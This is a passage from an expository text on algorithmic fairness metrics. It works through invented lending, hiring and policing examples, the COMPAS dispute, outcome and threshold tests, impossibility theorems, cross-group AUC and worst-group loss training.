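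The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Hedden allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and Hardt and colleagues say that violating their criterion is not proof of it. To show why, they construct two worlds in which outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score adds a penalty for group membership to a neutral measure of behaviour. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between groups. No metric computed only from outcomes, groups and scores could distinguish the two worlds, so an auditor has to find out what the features mean to learn why a TPR gap exists.

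### Missing and mistaken outcomes

To compute these metrics, an auditor must know each person's outcome. With selective labels, an organisation learns outcomes only for people who received one of the decisions, just as the bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Robert Guion noticed this problem in hiring in 1966, because an employer sees who succeeds only after choosing whom to employ.

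Ignoring the missing outcomes makes the metric useless. The bank knows the outcomes only of people it approved, so the TPR and FPR among people with known outcomes are both 1.00 in both groups. Any bank would appear to satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

Guessing the missing outcomes can be worse, because the result looks informative. In the original example, the TPR is 0.80 in both groups. The bank refused 500 people in group 1, 100 of whom would have repaid, and 680 in group 2, 40 of whom would have repaid. An analyst who assumes that 10% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid gets a TPR of 400/450 = 0.89 in group 1 and 160/228 = 0.70 in group 2. The gap of 0.19 comes entirely from the assumption. A correction that equalises error rates among people with known outcomes can also leave a gap among everyone else.

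Label bias is a different problem, in which a record exists but differs from the truth in a way that depends on the group. The table shows how several kinds of recording error in group 2 would affect that group's TPR. Group 1's records are accurate throughout, and its TPR is 0.80.

| Records in group 2 | Recorded repayers | Of whom approved | Recorded TPR | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
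| Miss a quarter of repayers, regardless of the decision | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Count a tenth of defaulters as repayers, regardless of the decision | 280 | 176 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Miss 50 of the 80 repayers whom the bank refused | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the errors create a gap between groups that the bank treats equally, and in the last row they hide a real gap. The last row could realistically happen if the bank fills in missing outcomes using its own score, because those 50 people already scored as poor risks. Even in the second row, the errors raise Group 2's recorded FPR from 0.20 to 200/850, or about 0.24, because the 50 missing repayers now count as defaulters and 40 of them have loans.

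Criminal justice has a severe version of this problem because courts observe arrests, not offences. Long thinks the COMPAS scores probably do mislead judges, because biased policing can make rearrest a distorted measure of reoffending. Correcting the records could widen ProPublica's gap. Suppose that 200 of the 1,488 white defendants without a rearrest had in fact reoffended, and that COMPAS had rated 52% of them as higher risk, the same share as among white defendants who were rearrested. Counting those 200 as reoffenders would lower the white FPR from 23.5% to about 19%, and the gap would widen unless the black FPR fell too.

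## Decision-conditioned metrics: comparing people who received the same decision

The makers of COMPAS answered their critics by grouping defendants by rating and then comparing how often those of each race were arrested again. Decision-conditioned metrics all work this way, comparing outcomes across groups among people who received the same decision. Predictive parity requires the PPV, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a), to be the same for every group a. A companion criterion requires the false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = a), to be equal across groups. In lending, this rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Our bank fails both criteria, with PPVs of 0.80 and 0.50 and false omission rates of 0.20 and 0.06.

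Sufficiency, applied to decisions, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Once we know whether the bank approved someone, knowing their group doesn't help us predict repayment. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a perfect system always satisfies sufficiency, as it does equalized odds. They also explain that many auditors stop at PPV because decision-makers mostly want to know that a positive prediction is correct. Another reason is that a bank can compute the PPV from its own records. The names vary, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses "predictive parity" for equality of both rates.

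For scores, sufficiency requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) to be the same in every group at each value r. Calibration within groups also requires that probability to equal r, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. If a score satisfies sufficiency, the bank can easily meet this extra requirement by replacing each value with the repayment rate observed at that value. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so they can't be probabilities. When Chouldechova (2017) calls them approximately "well-calibrated" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, she therefore means that they approximately satisfy sufficiency.

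### Why a score should mean the same for everyone

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue that calibration within groups removes a reason to treat people from different groups differently when they have the same score. If a score of 0.7 went with a 70% chance of repayment for women and 50% for men, a loan officer who noticed this would have a clear incentive to do so.

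COMPAS seems to fail this test for sex. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61.2% of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The high-risk label covers scores from 8 to 10, so women clustering at 8 could account for part of the gap. But a judge who sees only the label will overestimate the danger from women. The company that makes COMPAS sells a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

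Calibration is a weak guarantee on its own, because a lender can deliberately leave a calibrated score uninformative. Suppose our bank ignores everything it knows about individuals and scores each applicant at their group's base rate, 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. This score is perfectly calibrated within groups. With a cut-off of 0.4, the bank approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 2, including the 200 people there who would repay. Redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods while ignoring evidence about individual creditworthiness, worked in much the same way.

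### Equal PPV and calibration are different demands

A calibrated score with a single cut-off usually won't produce equal PPVs. Consider another bank, with 100 applicants from a town and 100 from nearby villages. In both places some applicants are safe, with a 90% chance of repaying, and the others are borderline, with a 60% chance. The bank's scores match these chances exactly, and it approves everyone whose score is above 0.5, which is all of them.

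| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants (score 0.9) | 80 | 20 |
| Borderline applicants (score 0.6) | 20 | 80 |
| Expected repayments | 72 + 12 = 84 | 18 + 48 = 66 |
| PPV | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The bank applies the same rule to everyone and its score is calibrated in both places, yet the PPVs differ by 18 percentage points, only because the mix of applicants above the cut-off differs. If the bank raises the cut-off to 0.7, only safe applicants get loans and the PPV is 0.90 in both places. Moving the cut-off can therefore create or remove predictive parity, but it does not affect calibration, which is a property of the score.

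Equal PPVs can also hide a bad score. Suppose each place has 50 safe and 50 borderline applicants, but the bank has mixed up the villagers' files and reversed their scores, giving the safe ones 0.6 and the borderline ones 0.9. If it approves everybody, the PPV is still 0.75 in both places. Calibration guarantees predictive parity only when the score has just two values, and so amounts to a decision.

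Baumann and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who maximizes benefit under predictive parity will sometimes select the least promising people in one group. The town and the villages illustrate this if we multiply the number of villagers by ten. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so that a safe loan is worth 0.8 on average and a borderline one 0.2. The bank could equalize the PPVs by refusing 750 of the 800 borderline villagers, which would raise the villages' PPV to 0.84 and cost 150 units. It would lose only 60 units by instead refusing 75 of the 80 safe townspeople, the best applicants in town, which would lower the town's PPV to 0.66.

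Under statistical parity or equal opportunity, by contrast, the best policy is always to take the highest scorers in each group. Baumann and colleagues find that the best rule under full sufficiency is more complicated and, in all but one of the groups, still passes over some people in favour of others with lower scores.

### The outcome test

Economists were comparing PPVs decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which looks for discrimination in lending by comparing how loans turn out. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally good minority applicants. Researchers have since applied the test widely to police searches, where the PPV is called the hit rate and is the share of searches that turn up contraband. Unlike a loan, a search is a burden,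 so a low hit rate for one group is the sign of possible discrimination. It suggests that officers search that group's members on weaker evidence.

In the example of the town and the villages, the bank holds everyone to the same standard. But town borrowers repay more often, so someone using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank holds townspeople to a higher standard. A lender's standard affects the marginal applicant, who only just gets a loan, but the PPV is an average over all borrowers, including many who were never near the cut-off. Economists call these borrowers infra-marginal, and the distortion they cause is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

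*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example involving police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The officers' rule is neutral, even though the lower hit rate for black drivers suggests bias against them.

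Simoiu and colleagues developed the "threshold test" to estimate the officers' standards directly. They assume that the chances of carrying contraband follow a curve of a particular shape for each race in each police department, then find the curves and search thresholds that best reproduce the observed search and hit rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

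| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimated a threshold of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggested discrimination against black drivers. One explanation is that stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time,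 so they raise the hit rate but don't show what threshold officers apply in doubtful cases.

These thresholds are estimates that depend partly on the assumed shape of the curves. Each combination of race and department has two observed rates but three unknown quantities, so the model has to pool information across departments.

### The robust outcome test

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) introduces the robust outcome test, which relies on weaker assumptions by combining the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. In lending, it indicates discrimination against a group only if the group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay more often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

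The test is correct when the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. This property requires that, as applicants' chance of repaying rises, the share who belong to group 1 either keeps rising or keeps falling. It tends to hold when good risks are about equally hard to tell from bad ones in each group. If it holds and a bank uses the same cut-off for everyone, the group with the higher base rate has at least as high an approval rate and at least as high a repayment rate as the other group. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore face a higher cut-off.

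Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on online loans, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by police, and law graduates taking the bar exam. In simulations based on those data, the robust test almost always identified the right direction of discrimination when it reached a conclusion, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured.

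They then applied both tests to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. The robust test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against black people in searches and 32 discriminated against Hispanic people, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they did black people, which conflicts with most other research on American policing.

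This is strong evidence, but the condition is an assumption in California. Officers there record many details of a stop only if they carry out a search, so nobody can estimate the risks of unsearched people well enough to check the condition. The preprint, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), gives an example of the test failing. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and 62% and 67% of those borrowers repay. Both groups face the same cut-off, but the test would indicate discrimination against the second because good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in that group.

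The robust test also misses a lot when base rates are far apart. Our original bank approves fewer people in group 2, and those it approves repay less often than those it approves in group 1, so the result is inconclusive. The bank would have to be considerably stricter with group 2 for group 2's PPV to exceed group 1's.

If an analyst has detailed records on each person, they can compare people with the same estimated risk instead. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) did this for 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York City in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They used the first half of the data to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon and the rest to compare frisk rates. At the same estimated risk, officers frisked black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap was only 3 or 4 points when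 adjusted for everything on the officers' forms, but that adjustment treats details such as "furtive movements" as legitimate reasons for a frisk, although they are poor predictors of weapons. The 15-point figure relies on risk estimates learned only from people whom officers frisked, but Jung and colleagues calculate that a large gap would remain even if those estimates were off, on average, by half the rate at which frisks turn up weapons.

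### Why the criteria conflict

The formula for PPV in terms of the base rate p, the TPR and the FPR can be rearranged to show why an auditor can't usually have equal PPVs and equal error rates together. Among N people, a system makes (1 − p) × N × FPR false positives and p × N × TPR true positives. Among people who get the positive decision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

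FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their FPRs can differ only through p / (1 − p), the odds of a positive outcome. Those odds are 1 in our bank's group 1 and 0.25 in group 2. Suppose the bank wants to raise group 2's PPV to 0.80, to match group 1's, while keeping its TPR at 0.80. By the identity, group 2's FPR must then be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05, a quarter of group 1's. With a PPV of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, group 2's TPR would have to be 3.2, which is impossible.

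Predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold with unequal base rates in one case, when the PPV is exactly 1 in both groups and the FPR is therefore 0 in both. A bank that could identify some applicants who were certain to repay would satisfy both metrics if it lent to half of all the repayers in each group and to no one else. Its false omission rates would still differ, because the repayers it missed would be a larger share of the refused applicants in group 1. Equalizing those rates as well would require perfect prediction.

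Kleinberg and colleagues prove the corresponding result for scores. They ask when a score can be calibrated within groups while repayers have the same average score in both groups and defaulters do too. The answer is that this is possible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The bank's numbers show why. Calibration forces the average score in each group to equal the base rate, 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. Let u be the average score of repayers and v that of defaulters, the same in both groups. Then:

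0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5

0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2

The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0. Every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, so the bank knows everyone's outcome in advance. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores that a loan officer assigns by intuition.

Weakening calibration doesn't necessarily make it compatible with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof by Stewart and colleagues that one weaker form still conflicts with them, although Nielsen and Stewart describe another that is compatible. When base rates differ, statistical parity also generally conflicts with both calibration and equal error rates.

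### COMPAS

The conflict became famous because both sides in the COMPAS dispute had valid findings. The following rates come from ProPublica's tables, which cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and count any score above 4 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
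| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the gaps in the two error rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the relevant figures were the PPV and the false omission rate, and that these were equal. They are closer than the error rates, but only roughly equal. A low rating was wrong for 35% of the black defendants who received one and 29% of the white defendants. With over 1,500 people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

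Chouldechova showed that, with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal PPVs could not also have equal error rates. She found that the error rates still differed at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that critics had called too low.

The identity also shows how much of the imbalance comes from the base rates. The FPR for black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants. The difference in the odds of a new arrest contributes a factor of 1.63, and the higher TPR for black defendants contributes 1.38. Their slightly higher PPV lowers the ratio, contributing a factor of 0.85. Given roughly equal PPVs, unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or where it would fall, so they are only part of an answer to ProPublica.

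Whether the imbalance harms anyone depends on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high risk. Among people who don't reoffend, average sentences would then differ between the races by the extra time multiplied by the difference in FPR. With one extra year and ProPublica's figures, black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who don't. If a high score instead led to a place in a support programme, the same imbalance would give them more help.

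The figures in Northpointe's defence are less reliable than ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the data inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the FPR and the false negative rate, since each is a share of people with the same outcome. It has a larger effect on the PPV, which Northpointe relied on. Putting the corrected base rate into the formula lowers the PPV for all defendants from 0.61 to about 0.52.

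### When the two families point in opposite directions

In the COMPAS data, the error rates suggest that the tool was harsh on black defendants, while the PPVs, read as an outcome test, suggest that it was slightly lenient toward them. Error rates and PPVs often point in opposite directions when base rates differ. In an invented example, a firm considers 1,000 candidates from each of two groups.

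| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates | 500, of whom the firm hires 425 | 200, of whom the firm hires 140 |
| Unqualified candidates | 500, of whom the firm hires 125 | 800, of whom the firm hires 120 |
| Share of hires who are mistakes | 125 / 550 = 23% | 120 / 260 = 46% |
| Share of qualified candidates rejected | 75 / 500 = 15% | 60 / 200 = 30% |

The firm's customers see only the people it hired. They notice that hires from group 2 are unqualified twice as often as hires from group 1 and conclude that the firm has lowered its standards for group 2. Qualified candidates from group 2 find that the firm rejects them twice as often as qualified candidates from group 1 and conclude that it has raised its standards for their group.

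The customers and the candidates both have their numbers right, but the customers' inference is much weaker. The firm is tougher on group 2, hiring a smaller share of its qualified candidates and a smaller share of its unqualified ones (15% against 25%). Mistakes still make up a larger share of group 2's hires, because 15% of 800 unqualified people is 120 bad hires, compared with 140 good ones. The candidates' figures at least describe how the firm treats people who are equally qualified. They don't prove a double standard either, since a single cut-off on a calibrated score can produce the same pattern. The robust outcome test would be inconclusive here.

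The remedies also conflict. If the firm raises its cut-off for group 2 to reduce mistaken hires, it will reject even more of that group's qualified candidates. If it lowers the cut-off to hire more qualified candidates, mistakes will normally become a larger share of the group's hires. Only better information about group 2's candidates can improve both figures, so the firm should probably start by collecting it.

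### How much does approximate equality help?

The impossibility results are about exact equality, which real systems don't achieve. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) considers the case where an auditor allows a small margin of error. In its analysis, large sets of models meet three fairness constraints at once, even though prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. Experiments on five real datasets support this.

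This is compatible with an approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, although the two seem to conflict at first. The approximate version shows that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, either the base rates must approach equality or prediction must approach perfection, but if an error of a few percentage points is allowed, both can be considerably far off.

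The identity gives a feel for the amounts. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, it permits PPVs of 0.65 and 0.60, TPRs of 0.60 and 0.65, and FPRs of 0.34 and 0.28. None of these gaps is larger than about six points, so an auditor with a tolerance of ten points would pass the tool on all three. (The identity shows only that the numbers are consistent, not that anyone could build such a tool from the available data.)

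Our bank has less room because its base rates are 50% and 20%. Suppose it keeps its current rates in group 1 and improves its score for group 2 until the PPV there is 0.75. Even if group 2's TPR is 0.85, its FPR is only 0.07, which is 13 points below group 1's. Better prediction in both groups would help more than a looser tolerance. With a PPV of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.90 in each group, the FPRs would be 0.047 and 0.012, a gap of less than four points. But group 1's FPR would still be four times group 2's, so an auditor who compared the FPRs as a ratio would see no improvement over a less accurate system whose PPV and TPR were each the same in both groups.

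Another approach is to satisfy sufficiency exactly and get as close as possible to equalized odds. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* shows how to find decision rules that do this. They often perform nearly as well as the best rule that satisfies sufficiency alone.

All of this takes the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people decide whether to comply with a rule based partly on how the system will classify them. In this model, a policymaker can keep error rates equal across groups and raise the stakes for one group, meaning how much better off a person is with the favourable classification, until both groups comply at the same rate. This makes the PPVs equal too. But if compliance is generally harder for one group, equal PPVs require larger stakes for that group, so the groups are treated unequally in their rewards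 and penalties instead of their error rates.

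## Metrics based on overall performance or on loss

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between error rates and PPVs can compare a system's overall performance across groups. Overall accuracy equality requires accuracy, P(D = Y | A = a), to be the same for every group a. Our bank satisfies it, with an accuracy of 0.80 in both groups.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the base rate p sets the weights in the formula for accuracy, p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR). Defaulters count for half of the result in group 1 and four fifths in group 2. If the bank refused everyone in group 2, it would be right about the 800 defaulters and wrong about the 200 repayers. Its accuracy there would still be 0.80, so it could pass.

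That bank would fail F1 equality. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and it falls to 0 when a bank approves no repayers. But F1 also depends on base rates. With the bank's actual decisions, it is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 in group 1 and 320 / 520 = 0.615 in group 2, even though TPR and FPR are the same in both. And because the formula leaves out true negatives, F1, unlike accuracy, depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive. If default is the positive class, F1 is still 0.80 in group 1 but rises to 0.86 in group 2, so group 2 now looks better served than group 1 instead of worse.

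### How well a score ranks people

Unlike accuracy and F1, which describe decisions at one cut-off, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) describes the score itself. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores above a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks people no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. AUC is attractive for comparing groups with different base rates because it does not depend on the cut-off or on the ratio of repayers to defaulters.

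The usual AUC gap compares the AUC within one group to the AUC within another, so it can miss severe disparities in how scores rank people across groups. Suppose every repayer in group 1 scores 80 and every defaulter 60, while in group 2 repayers score 50 and defaulters 30. The AUC is 1 in both groups. Yet a bank with a single cut-off of 55 would approve all of group 1, including defaulters, and nobody in group 2.

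*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) addresses this with the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, the chance that a random positive case from one group scores above a random negative case from the other. In the example, it is 1 for group 1's repayers against group 2's defaulters, and 0 for group 2's repayers against group 1's defaulters. The paper also shows that the AUC for the whole population is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group values. With our bank's numbers, 100,000 of the 910,000 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter are in the wrong order, all of them pairs from different groups, so the overall AUC is 0.89.

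Northpointe had defended COMPAS by citing similar AUCs within each racial group. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data to rank people who did not reoffend above people who reoffended violently. By this measure, the model did slightly better for black defendants, with a within-group AUC of 0.74, than for white defendants, with 0.70. But it ranked a black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, while it ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a black violent reoffender 81% of the time.

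To locate the problem, they compared each group's reoffenders with all non-reoffenders, and then each group's non-reoffenders with all reoffenders. The gap was larger in the first comparison (0.77 for black and 0.64 for white defendants) than in the second (0.70 and 0.78). They conclude that the model erred mainly by scoring risky white defendants too low. However, the model was well calibrated within each group and base rates differed, so some imbalance of this kind was to be expected. An xAUC gap is open to the same objections as a gap in error rates.

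Engineers who build filters for abusive comments use similar metrics, because these filters tend to associate words like "gay" and "muslim" with abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares comments that mention an identity with the rest of the data, called the background, and treats toxic comments as positive cases.

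| Metric | Compares | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | toxic and harmless comments that mention the identity | the model can't tell them apart |
| BPSN AUC | toxic background comments and harmless comments that mention the identity | false positives for the identity |
| BNSP AUC | harmless background comments and toxic comments that mention the identity | false negatives for the identity |

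All three can equal 1 even if the model scores every comment that mentions an identity slightly too high, as long as no harmless comment outscores a toxic one. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which is zero when a toxic comment that mentions the identity is as likely as not to outscore a toxic comment from the background. Even then, all these metrics look perfect if the identity's scores are more spread out but have the same average, and toxic and harmless comments' scores don't overlap.

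### Group loss

A group's loss is the average of a loss function, or penalty for error, over its members. If each wrong decision counts as 1 and each correct one as 0, the loss is the error rate. Squared error is (R − Y)², so a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if the applicant defaults. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual outcome, which gives 0.22 and 1.61 in the same two cases.

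Losses of the last two kinds suit training because they change smoothly. A training algorithm makes many small adjustments to a model, choosing those that reduce the loss. Accuracy and TPR change only when somebody's score crosses the cut-off, which a small adjustment usually doesn't cause, so the algorithm can't use them to choose its adjustments.

Loss-based metrics suit auditing less well. Outside auditors often see decisions without scores, and a gap of 0.05 in log loss means little to an applicant. Losses are also hard to compare across groups. If a lender knows nothing about individuals and scores everyone at their group's base rate p, its squared error is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 in our group 1 and 0.16 in group 2, even though the lender knows equally little about the applicants in both.

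### What each quantity does to training

Suppose an engineer can choose between three models for two groups of equal size.

| Model | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Average | Gap | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Compromise | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Equalized | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it picks the first model. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) defines perfect fairness as equal group losses and proposes penalising departures from it. One version minimises the average loss plus λ times the standard deviation of the group losses, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their losses. The compromise model then has the lowest penalised loss when λ is between 0.2 and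 1, and the equalized model has the lowest when λ is above 1.

The second switch is the troubling one, since the equalized model does nothing for group 2 and makes group 1 worse off. The algebra shows why it happens. As long as group 2 has the higher loss, the penalised objective equals

½ × (1 − λ) × (group 1 loss) + ½ × (1 + λ) × (group 2 loss)

When λ is above 1, the weight on group 1's loss is negative, so the algorithm can improve its objective by making worse predictions for group 1.

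Penalising the variance of group losses instead of the standard deviation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The variance here is a quarter of the squared gap, so the penalty weakens as the gap shrinks, and the equalized model is preferred only if λ exceeds 20. A related method penalises the variance of loss across individuals, which indirectly limits gaps between groups. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) reports that training with this penalty can halve the variance without a significant drop in accuracy.

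Worst-group training minimises the largest group loss and ignores the gap between groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proposed it for classification, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that provably gets close to the best solution when each training step can be solved exactly. The algorithm starts with weights equal to the groups' shares of the data and trains a model on the weighted loss. It then multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of that group's loss, retrains, and repeats. If the first model had losses of 0.10 and 0.30, one round with a step size of 1 would move the weights from 50:50 to about 45:55. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds. Because the weights never become negative, a group's errors never improve the weighted objective.

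Williamson and Menon propose a third objective, the conditional value at risk, which comes from finance and falls between average and worst-group loss. It averages the losses of only the worst-off share of groups, and the engineer chooses the size of that share.

### The case for worst-group loss

In the table, the compromise and the equalized model have the same worst-group loss, so hurting group 1 does not improve this objective. Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the model with the lowest overall error, which here is the compromise.

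They also prove a more general result, which states the levelling-down objection as a theorem. If a model gives every group the same error, g, then the model with the smallest worst-group error among the same set of candidates gives no group an error above g. Otherwise the first model would have the smaller worst-group error. Every group therefore does at least as well under worst-group training as under equality.

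In their experiments on predicting hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, moving from the worst-group solution to equal errors did nothing but raise the errors for winter and autumn. The increase was larger on COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and sex. Worst-group training produced error rates between about 0.295 and 0.325, while an algorithm that equalized the errors produced 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. Equality accounts for only part of that increase, since spoiling predictions at random for the better-served groups would have equalized everyone at about 0.325. The rest reflects the limits of the models and the training method, but engineers have to work with such methods. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) observes that fairness penalties often yield models that could improve for one group without harming any other, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine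 Learning* (2023) criticises many current fairness measures for achieving equality by making every group worse off.

Worst-group loss also has weaknesses. Minimising the worst group's FPR alone is trivial, because a bank that approves nobody has an FPR of 0 in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore minimise overall error while keeping the FPR below a cap. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, points out that in some cases worst-group training changes nothing, because ordinary training has already minimised the worst group's loss. The estimate is also limited by the data on the smallest group, whose loss in new data may differ considerably from its loss in training.

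A deeper problem is that the group with the highest loss may just be the hardest to predict. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that absolute losses aren't comparable when groups differ in predictability. They start from a baseline, such as giving everyone the average outcome, and ask what fraction of the possible improvement a model achieves for each group:

relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss)

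Predicting the overall base rate of 0.35 for every applicant to our bank gives a squared error of 0.2725 in group 1 and 0.1825 in group 2. Suppose a model reduces these errors to 0.17 and 0.14, while the best model for each group alone would reduce them to 0.15 and 0.08. Worst-group training would concentrate on group 1 because its loss is higher. But the model already achieves 84% of the possible reduction in error for group 1 and only 41% for group 2.

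One could instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest it could be. Han and colleagues show how this can go wrong when predicting income from age in census data from North Dakota. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, who would have been better off with the baseline. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. Relative improvement seems a better guide than raw loss, although it requires estimating the lowest achievable loss, which is difficult for a small group.

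### When the best possible model performs unequally

Differences in predictability also cause trouble for auditors, because a performance gap may come from the population rather than from a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when even a perfectly fitted model would leave a gap. They assume that predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves the fairness goal. They consider this justified when people at higher risk gain more from the treatment and there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies. The assumption doesn't hold for the firm whose managers underrate women's work, because accurate predictions of the ratings would reproduce the managers' bias.

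Their benchmark is a score that equals the true chance of the outcome given a person's features. The group-blind version uses only those features, and the group-aware version also uses group membership. They use causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to describe how groups can differ. In some graphs the features cause the outcome, as income affects repayment, and in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Group membership is associated with a hidden factor, such as living conditions, that causes the features or the outcome, but membership doesn't cause either one.

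The names in the table usually describe changes from one population to another, but here they describe differences between groups within a single population.

| Setting | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of features | the chance of the outcome given the features |
| Outcome shift | the chance of the outcome given the features | the mix of features |
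| Label shift | the base rate | the features of people with a given outcome |
| Presentation shift | the features of people with a given outcome | the base rate |

Two further "complex" settings combine the first pair and the second pair. In none of the six does the best possible score, group-blind or group-aware, guarantee equal performance. It guarantees less than that:

| Setting | Best group-blind score | Best group-aware score |
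|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | sufficiency | sufficiency |
| Label shift | equalized odds at any shared cut-off | sufficiency |
| All others | neither | sufficiency |

Under label shift, any group-blind score satisfies equalized odds, however poorly it predicts, because the features of people with the same outcome have the same distribution in every group. A group-aware score predicts better but is not guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds. An auditor who treats unequal error rates as a defect would therefore mark down the more accurate model.

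### Weighted evaluation

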